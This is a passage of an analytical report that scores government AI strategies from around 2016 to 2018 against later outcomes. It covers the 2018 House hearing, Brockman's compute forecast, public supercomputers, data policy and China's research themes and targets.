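The European Union's main computing plan was EuroHPC, a joint programme that the European Commission proposed in January 2018 with about €1 billion of public money. The Commission wanted exascale machines, which perform at least a billion billion calculations a second, by 2022 or 2023. It mentioned AI as one of the uses but designed the programme mainly for science and industry in general. Europe's first exascale machine, JUPITER in Germany, opened in 2025.

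Compute received less attention in Britain. The House of Lords committee cited processing power as one reason for recent progress but focused on other matters. In 2017 an independent review for the government, by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, had recommended that research bodies coordinate their demand for computing capacity and negotiate for it together. This was a sensible way to get a lower price, but the recommendation did not call for buying much more compute.

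By the scoring rubric, all these plans for computing power are partial hits. Officials identified it as a driver of progress but did not rank it first, and where they gave a date, as in Europe, they missed it. The American plans deserve some leniency because the council was looking for research that companies would not fund, and companies were already buying computers.

### The hearing of 26 June 2018

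Two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives held a joint hearing on AI on 26 June 2018. The hearing is the best natural test of foresight in this period because a witness gave legislators a numerical forecast about compute, with a deadline, and they had the chance to respond. The transcript is the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

Several members of Congress already saw computing as important. Daniel Lipinski, the senior Democrat on the research subcommittee, said that AI was advancing quickly "because of the rapid development of computational power". Randy Weber, who chaired the energy subcommittee, attributed the progress to parallel-processing hardware and growing volumes of data. Weber was proud of Summit, a supercomputer at a Department of Energy laboratory that had been declared the world's fastest the day before he spoke.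 The department expected to have exascale machines by 2021, and Weber said these would let researchers using AI take on bigger problems.

The first witness was Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes and advises Congress. In his written statement, *Artificial Intelligence*, experts brought together by GAO warned that AI researchers needed storage and processing that were expensive and sometimes hard to obtain at the necessary scale. The statement then sets out four policy considerations and four areas for research, which cover matters such as data sharing, regulation, labelled data and ethics, but not the shortage of computing.

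The next speaker was Greg Brockman, co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company little known outside the field. Brockman told the members that AI depends on data, computing power and algorithms, and that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, growing 300,000-fold in total. OpenAI expected this growth to continue for another five years "using only today's proven hardware technologies", without breakthroughs in quantum or optical computing. Brockman compared the growth to a phone battery that lasts a day, then 800 years, and then, five years later, 100 million years.

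The figures came from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), published six weeks earlier. The study plotted the training compute of well-known systems, from the image recognition network AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind announced in 2017. It now gives the doubling time as 3.4 months. The overview in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* explains that the study measured compute because it can be counted, while algorithms and data are difficult to track. It also cautions that using massive compute sometimes just exposes the shortcomings of current algorithms.

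The third witness, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, argued for public research and closer ties between AI and the study of the human mind. She described AI as a young science with a long way to go.

Lipinski then asked why Brockman thought that general AI might come sooner than the GAO did. Brockman pointed to the growth in computing power, which had increased 300,000-fold in the period. Under Moore's law, by which chips double in power about every 18 months, it would have grown 12-fold. Brockman spoke of "ten orders of magnitude" of growth, which matches the past increase multiplied by the forecast one (300,000 × 145,000 is about 4 × 10¹⁰). Persons agreed that computing, data and algorithms were advancing together, but said that many experts were "mildly skeptical" about how fast general AI would follow.

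Paul Tonko of New York asked what universities needed to excel in AI. Brockman said they were finding it hard to compete with companies, partly because of salaries and partly because of computing power. He said OpenAI's latest result, a system that played the video game Dota 2, had needed a cluster of around 10,000 machines, and it was unclear how academics could get access to anything similar. Brockman added that "there needs to be some story" for how they could, and Tonko ended his questions there.

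Bill Foster of Illinois, a physicist who had used neural networks in the 1990s, understood the point best. He had recently tried a modern machine learning program and found the algorithms "not so different" but the increase in computing power "breathtaking". He told the hearing that even without brilliant new algorithms, "there's going to be a huge leap forward". Foster underrated the algorithms, since Google had published the transformer a year earlier, but he was right about the leap. He then turned to the effects on jobs and Congress's shortage of technical advisers. Nobody asked what the next generation of training runs would cost, or whether the government should pay for any of them. Brockman had not asked for money either. OpenAI's main recommendation was that the government start measuring AI progress.

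### Checking Brockman's forecast

Five years contain about 17 doublings at the rate Brockman gave:

60 months ÷ 3.5 months ≈ 17.1

2^17.1 ≈ 145,000

The battery comparison implies nearly the same number, because 100 million years is 125,000 times 800 years. Brockman was more cautious at one point in his written testimony, predicting only "substantial increases in compute each year" for at least five years. But he also wrote that OpenAI expected the trend to continue, so it is fair to test the number.

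At the time of the hearing, AlphaGo Zero held the record for training compute, at roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, three months before the forecast's deadline. The company did not disclose the model's training compute, but outside researchers estimate about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table compares the resulting growth with the forecast and with the recent trend for leading language models, which Epoch AI estimates at fivefold a year.

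| Measure | Growth |
|---|---|
| Brockman's rate, over five years | 145,000-fold |
| Five times a year, over five years | 3,100-fold |
| Actual record, AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4 | about 130-fold |
| Moore's law at 18 months, over five years | 10-fold |

The forecast was therefore nearly 50 times too high against the later trend and about 1,000 times too high against the actual record. Google's Gemini Ultra, which the company announced in December 2023 and released in February 2024, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting it would raise the actual growth to about 300-fold, but it came after the deadline.

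The two lower figures differ because AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing enormous numbers of games against itself, was an unusually large run for its time, and language models in 2018 used far less compute. The record for training compute then hardly moved for more than two years. GPT-3, in 2020, used only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero, while Brockman's rate would have predicted about 500 times as much. His forecast was about the largest runs of any kind, and for those it was much too high. It would have been too low for language models if applied to the first GPT, the new OpenAI network Brockman had mentioned that learned by reading 7,000 books. That model used around 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and GPT-4 used about a million times more.

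Money explains most of the failure. AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards, so for several years afterwards researchers could multiply their compute by using more of the hardware that large companies already owned. Further growth becomes expensive once a training run fills a data centre. If growth had continued at the old rate, a run in mid-2023 would have used about 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 1,100 times as much compute as GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, so a run on that scale would have cost over $100 billion at similar prices.

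The problem was already visible two weeks after the hearing, when Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the rate of growth "astoundingly fast" and examined what would happen if experiments kept growing at that pace. A later report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also called *AI and Compute*, noted that the compute used for breakthrough models had grown at roughly the pace of Moore's law before 2012. It concluded that the faster trend could not last because of cost, chip supply and the difficulty of running so many chips together.

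Brockman's judgement about hardware has proved much more accurate. Developers trained every leading model of the following five years on GPUs or similar conventional chips, not on quantum or optical computers. However, OpenAI was tracking more than 45 hardware startups and expected their products to keep the trend going, but Nvidia and Google, both already established in 2018, supplied most of the chips.

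Brockman also wrote in his testimony that data and compute were "rapidly becoming less significant bottlenecks". He expected compute to become so plentiful that it would stop holding researchers back. Although he emphasized compute more than any other witness, he described it as a lasting constraint only for universities. The leading companies have instead found a use for all the compute they could buy, and it has become their largest expense.

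Brockman named a driver of progress, gave a date and chose the right hardware, but he got the rate of growth badly wrong. The error matters less than its size suggests, because an official who had planned for even 100-fold growth would have been much better prepared than one who planned for the 10-fold growth implied by Moore's law. Brockman made the forecast as a witness, and the committee did not adopt it.

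### Why public supercomputers did not train the leading models

On the day of the hearing, the US government owned a machine that could in principle have matched the largest training run in history. Summit had 27,648 GPUs, each capable of 125 trillion operations a second at the low precision that neural networks use. If a training program had kept them busy a third of the time, Summit would have needed this long to repeat AlphaGo Zero's training:

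27,648 × (125 × 10¹²) × ⅓ ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

(1.6 × 10²³) ÷ (1.15 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 139,000 seconds, or about 39 hours

Few programs in 2018 could have used so many chips that well, but the calculation shows that a lack of hardware was not what kept the government from the frontier.

Part of the explanation is that public laboratories divide supercomputer time among many projects, and scientists must apply for it. Weber's examples of what AI could do for the Department of Energy involved new materials, particle collisions and fusion reactors. Training GPT-4 would have occupied the whole of Frontier, the department's first exascale machine, for nearly two months at the same one-third efficiency. A laboratory director would have found it hard to turn away every other user for that long before anyone knew how useful language models would be. A company with a product to sell could take the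 risk of reserving its machines for one project.

Public laboratories buy computers slowly and for purposes other than AI. Simulations of weather or nuclear reactions often need numbers accurate to 64 bits, while neural networks train well with 16 or fewer, so part of the money spent on a simulation machine buys precision that AI does not need. Frontier passed the exascale mark in May 2022, a year later than the US Department of Energy had expected in 2018, and a laboratory then keeps such a machine for years. Companies add new chips continually, and Epoch AI estimates that they can now build a one-gigawatt data centre in about two years.

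The gap has since become very large. According to Epoch AI, the biggest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip analysts use as a common unit. Frontier has the capacity of about 15,000, or one per cent as much.

Spending followed the same pattern. In the table below, the Defense Department's figure is the one Chairman Lamar Smith gave at the 2018 hearing, and the federal total comes from the National Science and Technology Council's 2016 report.

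| Spender | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US government, 2015 | $1.1 billion | All unclassified AI-related research |
| US Defense Department, 2016 | $600 million | Unclassified AI investment |
| EuroHPC, 2018 plan | About €1 billion | Supercomputers and related research, over several years |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | Compute and infrastructure |

These figures cover different things and are up to 11 years apart, so they give only a sense of scale. Still, one company now spends about nine times as much on computing in three months as the US government spent on all its unclassified AI research in 2015.

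In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council correctly predicted that the private sector would be the main engine of progress in AI, at a time when most of the field's famous results still came from small teams with modest budgets. It also warned that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and their progress harder to monitor. That has happened too, which is why we have only an outside estimate of the compute used for GPT-4. The council did not foresee how much the companies' advantage would depend on computers. It used its forecast to argue for public funding of basic research, but by 2018 Brockman was telling Congress that companies were doing basic research as well, and that universities could not afford the machines to join in.

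### What later official reviews found

Governments have since described compute as a gap in their plans. In a February 2023 guide to national computing capacity for AI, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that many countries had AI strategies but none had data on its national AI compute or a targeted plan for it. This is strong evidence that governments did not foresee how much compute would matter, because a government that regarded it as the main constraint would at least have measured how much it had.

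A month later, an independent review for the British government, led by the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani, reported that Britain had fallen from third in the world for supercomputing capacity in 2005 to tenth in 2022. It had 1.3 per cent of the world's capacity and none of the top 25 machines. The review recommended an exascale computer and, more urgently, at least 3,000 advanced GPUs for AI researchers. The rankings leave out most private data centres, so they are a poor measure of what British companies could rent, but they show how little computing power a British academic could use without paying a cloud provider.

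Governments can be criticized more strongly for failing to track computing power, which they had all named as an input to AI, than for not building machines to compete with Google or OpenAI. Because they didn't track it, they learned late that their universities and regulators had little access to it. Neither review proves that governments should have built such machines. Companies supplied the compute for the leading models without government plans, and a state that had spent billions on GPUs in 2018 would have owned outdated chips by 2023.

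By 2025 American policy had changed. In January President Biden's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* said that building AI required "enormous private-sector investments", especially in computing clusters and the energy to run them. In November President Trump's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* directed the Department of Energy to build a shared computing platform for AI in science, combining the national laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud services. Public machines therefore have a large role in using AI for research, while companies continue to build the clusters that train the leading models.

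## Was big data the right bet?

Governments were right that AI systems would need far more data, but mostly wrong about its source. They expected it to come from public records, hospitals, factories and their own citizens' online activity, but developers trained the leading models mainly on text and code that anyone could download from the internet.

### What governments meant by big data

"Big data" covered several policies. The most common was to open up official datasets. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council told American agencies to "prioritize open training data" and suggested an "Open Data for AI" initiative to release large numbers of government datasets. The council mainly wanted to help researchers work on social problems, and only partly to speed up AI research in general. China's 2017 plan, in DigiChina's translation, calls for public data libraries and standard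 test datasets. In April 2018 the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* proposed making more traffic, weather and business data available for reuse.

Officials usually had labelled examples in mind. The Commission explained deep learning with the example of a system that learns from pictures of planes labelled by people. Villani and colleagues wrote that structuring and annotating data made it ten times more valuable, but warned that this work was slow and costly. Both descriptions fitted the successful commercial systems of the time.

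The Villani mission also wanted companies to pool data within an industry. It believed that American and Chinese platforms had already won the contest for personal data, and forecast that the next would be over "sector-specific data", where "France and Europe can make their mark". It chose health, transport, the environment and defence as priorities. Because about 90 per cent of businesses in one European survey did not share data with other businesses, the mission wanted the state to act as a trusted go-between and, in some cases, to compel companies to publish their data. Its main example was driverless cars, because no manufacturer could record every road and weather condition alone.

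Britain's version was the data trust, a set of standard agreements under which organisations could share data safely. It was the first recommendation of the Hall-Pesenti review, which the government published as *Recommendations of the review* (2017).

China's State Council listed "massive data resources", together with technical skill, high demand and an open market, as "China's unique advantage". The European Commission took the claim seriously, noting that companies were using the personal data of China's 800 million internet users, more than in the United States and the European Union combined, to develop AI products.

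### The data that trained the leading models

The image recognition contest that impressed officials in 2016 gave each entrant about 1.2 million photographs, which online workers had labelled by hand. The need for hand labelling limited the size of such datasets. Pretraining a language model requires no labels, so its datasets could grow as fast as the computing power used to process them.

The table shows the growth, using figures from Epoch AI. The units are words or tokens, depending on the model, so small differences mean little.

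| Model | Date | Developer | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | OpenAI, US | 1 billion |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | OpenAI, US | 11 billion |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI, US | 370 billion |
| CPM-Large | December 2020 | Tsinghua University and Beijing Academy of AI, China | 17 billion |
| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | Inspur, China | 1 trillion |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI, US | 4.9 trillion |
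| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Meta, US | 16 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | DeepSeek, China | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Meta, US | 30 trillion |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Alibaba, China | 36 trillion |

Training data grew about 370-fold in the two years between OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-3, then about 100-fold in the nearly five years between GPT-3 and Qwen3, or 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI puts the average growth for language models since 2010 at 3.7-fold a year.

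Most of this text came from the open web, often through Common Crawl, an archive that a small American nonprofit has collected since 2008. Raw web pages are full of advertisements, duplicates and broken formatting, so developers discard most of them. For GPT-3, OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl and kept 570 gigabytes, a little over 1 per cent. Code is the other large source. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical recent mixture for a programming model, with 10.6 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code from public repositories. The model's developers also used synthetic data, which is text written by a model, to expand real programs with summaries, tests and translations into other programming languages.

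Post-training uses much less data than pretraining. In 2022 OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's attempts, using tens of thousands of prompts. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The Villani mission deserves some credit for cautioning that "the volume of data is not everything" and that small datasets could produce significant results with a suitable model.

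Since 2024 developers have also needed large collections of tasks whose answers a computer can check. Bengio and colleagues report that companies trained reasoning models on millions of chains of reasoning that the models had generated. Developers also build practice environments for agents, including close copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon. Beren Millidge estimated in 2025 that Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that supply human-made training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion, most of it from AI laboratories. Companies pay doctors and scientists to write questions and show their reasoning. This material did not exist in 2018, so a government that wanted to stockpile useful data then could not have found it in its archives.

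Public archives did contribute to pretraining. The Pile, a collection that the volunteer research group EleutherAI released at the end of 2020, includes American medical papers, court opinions and patents, as well as proceedings of the European Parliament. Material that public bodies produced, funded or hosted makes up about 190 of its 825 gigabytes. But 190 gigabytes of English is only about 50 billion tokens, less than 0.2 per cent of what Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen3. The useful part was also prose, since a language model learns very little from the statistical tables and sensor readings that make up much of a typical open data portal.

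### Did a larger population produce better models?

OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest evidence that records of citizens' behaviour were not decisive in building the best general-purpose models. Neither company had a search engine, a social network or access to government records when it trained its first successful models. Meta had billions of users but trained Llama 2, its main model of 2023, without data from its own products. India has far more internet users than the United States but has not produced a leading general-purpose model.

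China is a harder case, because its models are now very good. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model's strongest version matched the best closed models on many reasoning tests. Chinese companies disclose little about their training data, so outsiders can't rule out a contribution from domestic users, but Epoch AI's figures don't suggest one. In 2020, when China already had an enormous online population, CPM-Large was trained on about a twentieth as much text as GPT-3. By 2025, Alibaba and Meta were using similar amounts. If China had a lasting data advantage, it should not have started so far behind. Its developers caught up once they too were collecting text on a very large scale.

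A small country can now obtain data on a similar scale. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a South Korean model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70 per cent of them from collections that the American chipmaker Nvidia had released publicly. Its developers did not need a large population to supply the text, although this doesn't show that the model rivals the best ones.

The mathematics of training also weakens the claim. Suppose a country could give its developers twice as much data as their rivals had, and suppose, generously, that all of it was as useful as good web text. Under the loss formula with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens reaches this loss:

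1.69 + 406.4/(70 × 10⁹)^0.34 + 410.7/(10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.95

Doubling the tokens lowers it by less than 2 per cent, to about 1.92. Real citizen data would help less, since payment histories and location records contain little about grammar, law or programming.

Some evidence favours the claim. Google has more data about people's interests than almost any other company, owns YouTube and builds some of the best models. But it also has excellent researchers and designs its own chips, so it's unclear how much of its success comes from data. Companies with popular chatbots can learn from their users' questions and complaints, but they need a good AI product first, and no public study measures how much this feedback helps.

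Language has mattered more than population. Nearly half the pages in Common Crawl are in English and only about a twentieth are in Chinese, which gave developers of English-language models an early advantage. The Villani mission recognized this effect when it explained that software handled French less well than English because less French data was available.

In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) raised two doubts about the State Council's plan. The first was that officials were unlikely to lead AI development because private companies held the crucial data. The second was that much of that data was tied to a language, culture or place, so a Chinese company with an unrivalled Chinese-language system might not be able to sell it abroad. The first doubt has held up well. The second was reasonable when developers built a separate system for each language,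 but a general-purpose model applies much of what it learns in one language to others, and American companies now use Chinese models for work in English.

### Where a particular dataset did make the difference

Face recognition is the best case for the Chinese view. A system has to learn whether two photographs differ because of lighting or age or because they show different people, so it helps to have many images of each person. In American government tests in 2018, algorithms from the Chinese company Yitu were among the most accurate. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), studied Chinese face recognition firms that won police contracts. Firms whose contracts gave them access to more surveillance video later released more commercial software. Because all the firms compared had police contracts, this is good evidence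 that government data helped. Even in this field, the web was a major source of data. In 2016 Microsoft published about 10 million photographs of some 100,000 people, which it had collected online.

Protein structure prediction is the best case for open data. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and determining that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Since 1971, scientists have deposited their results in the Protein Data Bank, a free archive that several governments support. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 of these structures, and in 2020 it predicted many structures almost as accurately as experiments. The archive's American managers estimate that determining a structure costs about $100,000 on average, so the training set represented roughly $17 billion of mostly publicly funded research, which no company could have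 recreated in a few years.

Weather forecasting is a similar case, and the European Commission came close to predicting AI's progress in it. Its 2018 paper promoted reusing weather data and data from Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme. Google DeepMind later trained a forecasting model called GraphCast on 39 years of global weather records that a European forecasting centre had prepared for Copernicus. In 2023 the company reported that GraphCast was more accurate than the centre's leading forecasts on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures.

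Unlike most government records, these datasets had been checked by specialists for decades, recorded what the model had to predict, and were open for anyone to download. Open access helped science but gave no country an exclusive advantage. Both systems came from an American-owned company based in London. Few of the strategies acknowledged that a government that opens its data to the world can't expect to keep the benefit at home.

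### Scoring the data bets

| Bet | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data as a cause of AI progress (all the main documents) | Partial hit | Data was a driver, but the documents gave no dates, and France's first place for it is defensible rather than proven |
| A right to mine published text (Britain, France, EU) | Partial hit | This was the right kind of data, though officials saw mining mainly as a research tool |
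| Open government datasets (US, China, Britain, EU) | Miss for general-purpose models | They supplied a small part of the training text; a few scientific archives were essential in their own fields |
| Data trusts (Britain) | Miss | No leading model is known to depend on one |
| A large population's data (China, EU) | Miss for general-purpose models | It helped with face recognition |
| Pools of industry data (France, EU) | Undecided | Most of the planned pools are new or unfinished |

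The most far-sighted data policy was a minor one about copyright. The Hall-Pesenti review proposed that people who may read published research should normally also be free to mine it, meaning to extract information from it with software, unless this produced a substitute for the original works. Villani and colleagues wanted European copyright reform to permit text mining, and the Commission had already proposed an exception. Training a language model involves copying enormous amounts of published text, so these rules now affect AI developers much more than any open data portal does. The review also anticipated the main dispute, since authors and newspapers that sue AI companies often argue that the models' output replaces their work. The EU adopted its exceptions in 2019. Britain announced a broad one in 2022 and abandoned it the next year after protests from the creative industries.

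The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, gave data trusts a fair trial, running pilots on city services, food waste and the illegal wildlife trade and commissioning the consultancy London Economics to assess the economic case. Yet in 2021 the government's advisers were still asking for data trusts and a timetable for releasing public data, according to *The AI Council calls for a national AI strategy*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* records that Britain ranked joint first in the world in 2017 for publishing and using official data. But *Governing in the Age of AI* (Johnson and Refsum, 2025) described the country's data infrastructure as fragmented and its advantages as "being wasted". Part of the problem was that publishing a dataset is much easier than linking it to others, keeping it up to date and giving researchers safe access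 to the sensitive parts.

### Will public data matter more as web text runs out?

A defender of the strategies could reply that they were early rather than wrong. Web text is finite, and if developers exhaust it, they will have to look for data that is not on the web.

Forecasts of when that will happen have moved. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI predicted that developers would probably use up high-quality text before 2026. Two years later they estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. A simple projection falls inside that range. Qwen3 used 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, so the largest datasets could grow about 8.3-fold before reaching 300 trillion. At 2.5-fold a year, that takes

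log(8.3) ÷ log(2.5) ≈ 2.3 years

which points to the second half of 2027. Researchers have found that a model can read the same text about four times with little loss of benefit, which would add another year and a half.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as usable. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate of only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text, and several models in the table had already been trained on more than that. Their developers accepted more kinds of text, repeated the best of it and added synthetic data. Video could also supply 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ tokens, according to the same report, although a video frame carries less meaning than a paragraph. Synthetic data works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In subjects without such checks, a model that learns from other models' output may accumulate their errors.

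Public and industry data could become more valuable in subjects that web text covers poorly. Web text doesn't show how a particular group of patients responded to a drug over ten years, and a model can't reliably invent that information. In 2023, researchers in London trained a model called RETFound on 1.6 million unlabelled eye scans, mostly from a public hospital. It could then learn to detect several diseases from relatively few labelled examples. RETFound supports the Villani mission's forecast about sector data, but because it is a specialised medical system, it doesn't show that such data will improve general-purpose models.

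Sensors in factories, vehicles and buildings could produce far more data than the web contains, perhaps 10¹⁷ tokens a year according to an estimate Bengio and colleagues cite. Much of this data is repetitive, and companies own most of it. The European Health Data Space, Europe's largest attempt to pool data in one of the Villani mission's four sectors, became law in 2025, but most of its rules on reusing health records for research will not apply until 2029.

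## Did governments back the right methods and expect general-purpose models?

Governments named several of the methods that later drove AI, including unsupervised learning and reinforcement learning, but mostly in lists too long to guide a research budget. They were worse at predicting general-purpose models. American and British officials divided AI into narrow systems, built for one task, and general AI, which would match people across most mental tasks and seemed decades away. The general-purpose models of the 2020s fit neither description, because they can do many tasks but do some far better than others.

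### China's six research themes

China's July 2017 plan goes into the most detail about methods. Six of its eight "basic theories" are big data intelligence, cross-media computing, hybrid intelligence, swarm intelligence, autonomous control and high-level machine learning. The other two concern brain-inspired and quantum computing.

Under the theme of big data intelligence, the State Council asked for data-driven models "with natural language understanding at the core", in DigiChina's translation. Putting language at the centre was a good choice at a time when many of the best-known results concerned images and board games. The list of topics under this theme ends with "common AI data models", and the Chinese word translated as "common" probably also means general-purpose. But the State Council expected to reach language understanding by different methods from those that succeeded. The plan's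 section on key technologies asks for work on grammar logic and word-concept symbols, and for "knowledge maps", databases of billions of facts and the links between them. Today's language models learned grammar and facts through pretraining, so their developers wrote no grammar rules and built no such database.

Two of the nine topics under high-level machine learning became drivers of progress. Unsupervised learning, or learning without human labels, is the principle behind pretraining, and the State Council elsewhere singled it out as a difficult problem that needed a breakthrough. "Deep intensive learning" is almost certainly a literal translation of the Chinese for deep reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train models to reason. The other seven, such as privacy-preserving learning and active learning (in which a system chooses which examples people should label), have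 mattered much less to the leading models. Someone choosing two of the nine topics at random would have had a 1 in 36 chance of picking both drivers.

The State Council wanted cross-media computing, meaning systems that could relate text, images and sound to one another, and it correctly anticipated what the leading models can now do. But this ability is mostly a result of progress rather than a cause. Developers made the largest gains with text, then added images and sound to models that already worked.

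Swarm intelligence is the oddest of the themes. Officials used the term for large numbers of people cooperating online, with software to organise and reward them, eventually at a "national, tens-of-millions scale". DigiChina's translators also call it mass, crowd and collective intelligence, which are clearer names. Language models did learn from Wikipedia, programming forums and public code, all of which crowds of volunteers wrote, but those crowds formed without any help from a theory of swarm intelligence. Developers have also begun to run teams of AI agents on a single job, though this depends on already having capable models.

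Hybrid intelligence meant people and machines solving problems together, with a "human in the loop" and, in some projects, a direct link between brain and computer. Post-training with human feedback loosely fits the label because people's judgements shape the model, but the State Council was more interested in joint work on a task, such as driving or running a factory. Autonomous control concerned driverless cars, ships and robots, so it was closer to a use of AI than an enabling technology.

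Under its AI strategy, Canada built its institutes in cities known for deep learning and reinforcement learning. It chose those cities because good researchers already worked there, not because officials had compared these methods with the alternatives. In effect, this still ranked the two methods above others, and both went on to drive progress.

### What governments expected to come after deep learning

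Many officials and scientists thought that deep learning would soon need help from other methods. In its 2019 update, the National Science and Technology Council asked for research "beyond" machine learning on common sense, planning, probabilistic reasoning and knowledge representation, which it said would be necessary to achieve general-purpose AI. In 2016, the council had noted that a champion Go player needs only a few thousand games of practice, while a person would need hundreds of years to play as many games as AlphaGo did in training. It wanted new approaches that would let machines learn as people do, from a few examples, a hint or a demonstration. The council listed language processing research under human-AI collaboration, treating it as a way to communicate with machines rather than a way to make them more capable.

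This complaint about wasteful learning is still fair. A modern language model can learn a new task from two or three examples in a user's request, but only after pretraining on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Developers got the flexibility the council wanted by using more data rather than less.

DARPA, the American military's research agency, turned the same idea into a programme. It described the history of AI in waves. In the first, experts wrote rules for machines to follow, and in the second, machines learned statistical patterns from data. DARPA expected a third wave of systems that would build explanations of the world and adapt to new contexts. In September 2018 it announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion over several years. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the campaign's aims included more robust and secure systems, lower power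 and data use, explainable decisions and commonsense reasoning.

Models gained common sense by a different method from the one DARPA expected. In 2019 American researchers published HellaSwag, a test in which a machine chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. People scored above 95 per cent and the best models below 48 per cent. In 2023 GPT-4, the kind of system DARPA called second-wave, scored 95.3 per cent. Its training text may have included the test questions, but later models answer ordinary questions about the physical and social world well enough that the overall result is clear. DARPA was more accurate about reliability and explanation. Models still make confident mistakes, and their developers still can't fully explain why a model gives a particular answer.

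In Britain, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called machine learning the most successful branch of AI but said that this had not always been true and "may well not be the case in the future", so it wrote about AI as a whole. It also warned that excitement about AI would not last indefinitely, although it expected interest and investment to persist this time because companies were already using the technology in products. In its history of the field, the committee credited the revival of neural networks to a team under Geoffrey Hinton, whose networks could learn from unlabelled data, a detail that deserved more attention.

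Hinton also had doubts about backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each weight in a network should change. "My view is throw it all away and start again," he said in 2017, in a remark that The Register (2018) quoted alongside similar cautions from the neuroscientist Gary Marcus. Developers still use backpropagation to train every leading model. The committee's hedge was reasonable in 2018 because a founder of the field wanted to replace its central method, but nothing has yet displaced machine learning.

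| Method | Backed by | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning and reinforcement learning | Canada | Hit | Two methods, both drivers, chosen by concentrating money on them |
| Unsupervised and deep reinforcement learning | China | Partial hit | Both drivers, but among nine topics in one of eight themes |
| Language at the core of data-driven models | China | Partial hit | Right subject, but officials expected grammar and fact databases to matter |
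| Cross-media computing | China | Undecided | Models can now do it, but it has not been a main cause of progress |
| Swarm, hybrid and autonomous intelligence | China | Undecided | Target date of 2030; swarm intelligence looks weakest |
| New methods for common sense | US, DARPA | Miss | Larger language models supplied it first |
| New methods for reliability and explanation | US, DARPA | Undecided | The problems remain, and so far nobody has found a third wave that solves them |
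| A successor to machine learning | House of Lords | Undecided | An undated hedge, wrong so far |

The scoring rubric normally gives long-term research more time. The bet on common sense is an exception because more time wouldn't change its score. The ability now exists, and it came from a method that DARPA thought would fall short.

### China's targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

China's State Council, unusually, set dates for its goals. Most of these dates are for the country's position in AI or the size of its industry, so readers can learn less from them about which technologies officials expected to work.

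The State Council wanted Chinese AI to be "in step with globally advanced levels" by 2020. Chinese companies had reached that level in face recognition by then, but not in language models. The council also wanted major breakthroughs in basic theory and some world-leading technologies by 2025. Chinese companies had by then released some of the strongest open models, but the main theoretical advances of the period (the transformer, scaling laws, training on human feedback and the first reasoning models) came mostly from American companies and from Google DeepMind in London.

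One of the 2025 targets is closer to a technical forecast. The State Council expected AI "with autonomous learning ability" to make breakthroughs in many areas. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, and described an experimental version that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without examples written by people. OpenAI had released a reasoning model four months earlier but kept its method secret. The forecast counts as a partial hit because it was vague enough to fit several other outcomes.

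| Year | Target | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Technology in step with advanced levels | True of face recognition, not of language models | Partial hit |
| 2020 | Core AI industry above 150 billion yuan | Estimates run from about 150 to 300 billion | Met |
| 2025 | Breakthroughs by AI that learns autonomously | Reasoning models trained by trial and reward | Partial hit |
| 2025 | Theoretical breakthroughs and some world-leading technologies | Excellent open models, but most of the founding ideas came from elsewhere | Partial hit |
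| 2025 | Core AI industry above 400 billion yuan | Officials reported about 500 billion in 2022 | Met |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre; core industry above 1 trillion yuan | Not yet due | Undecided |

The industry targets are easy to meet because officials can decide what belongs to the "core" industry. They are more interesting for the growth that they imply:

2020 to 2025: (400 ÷ 150)^(1/5) ≈ 1.22, or 22 per cent a year

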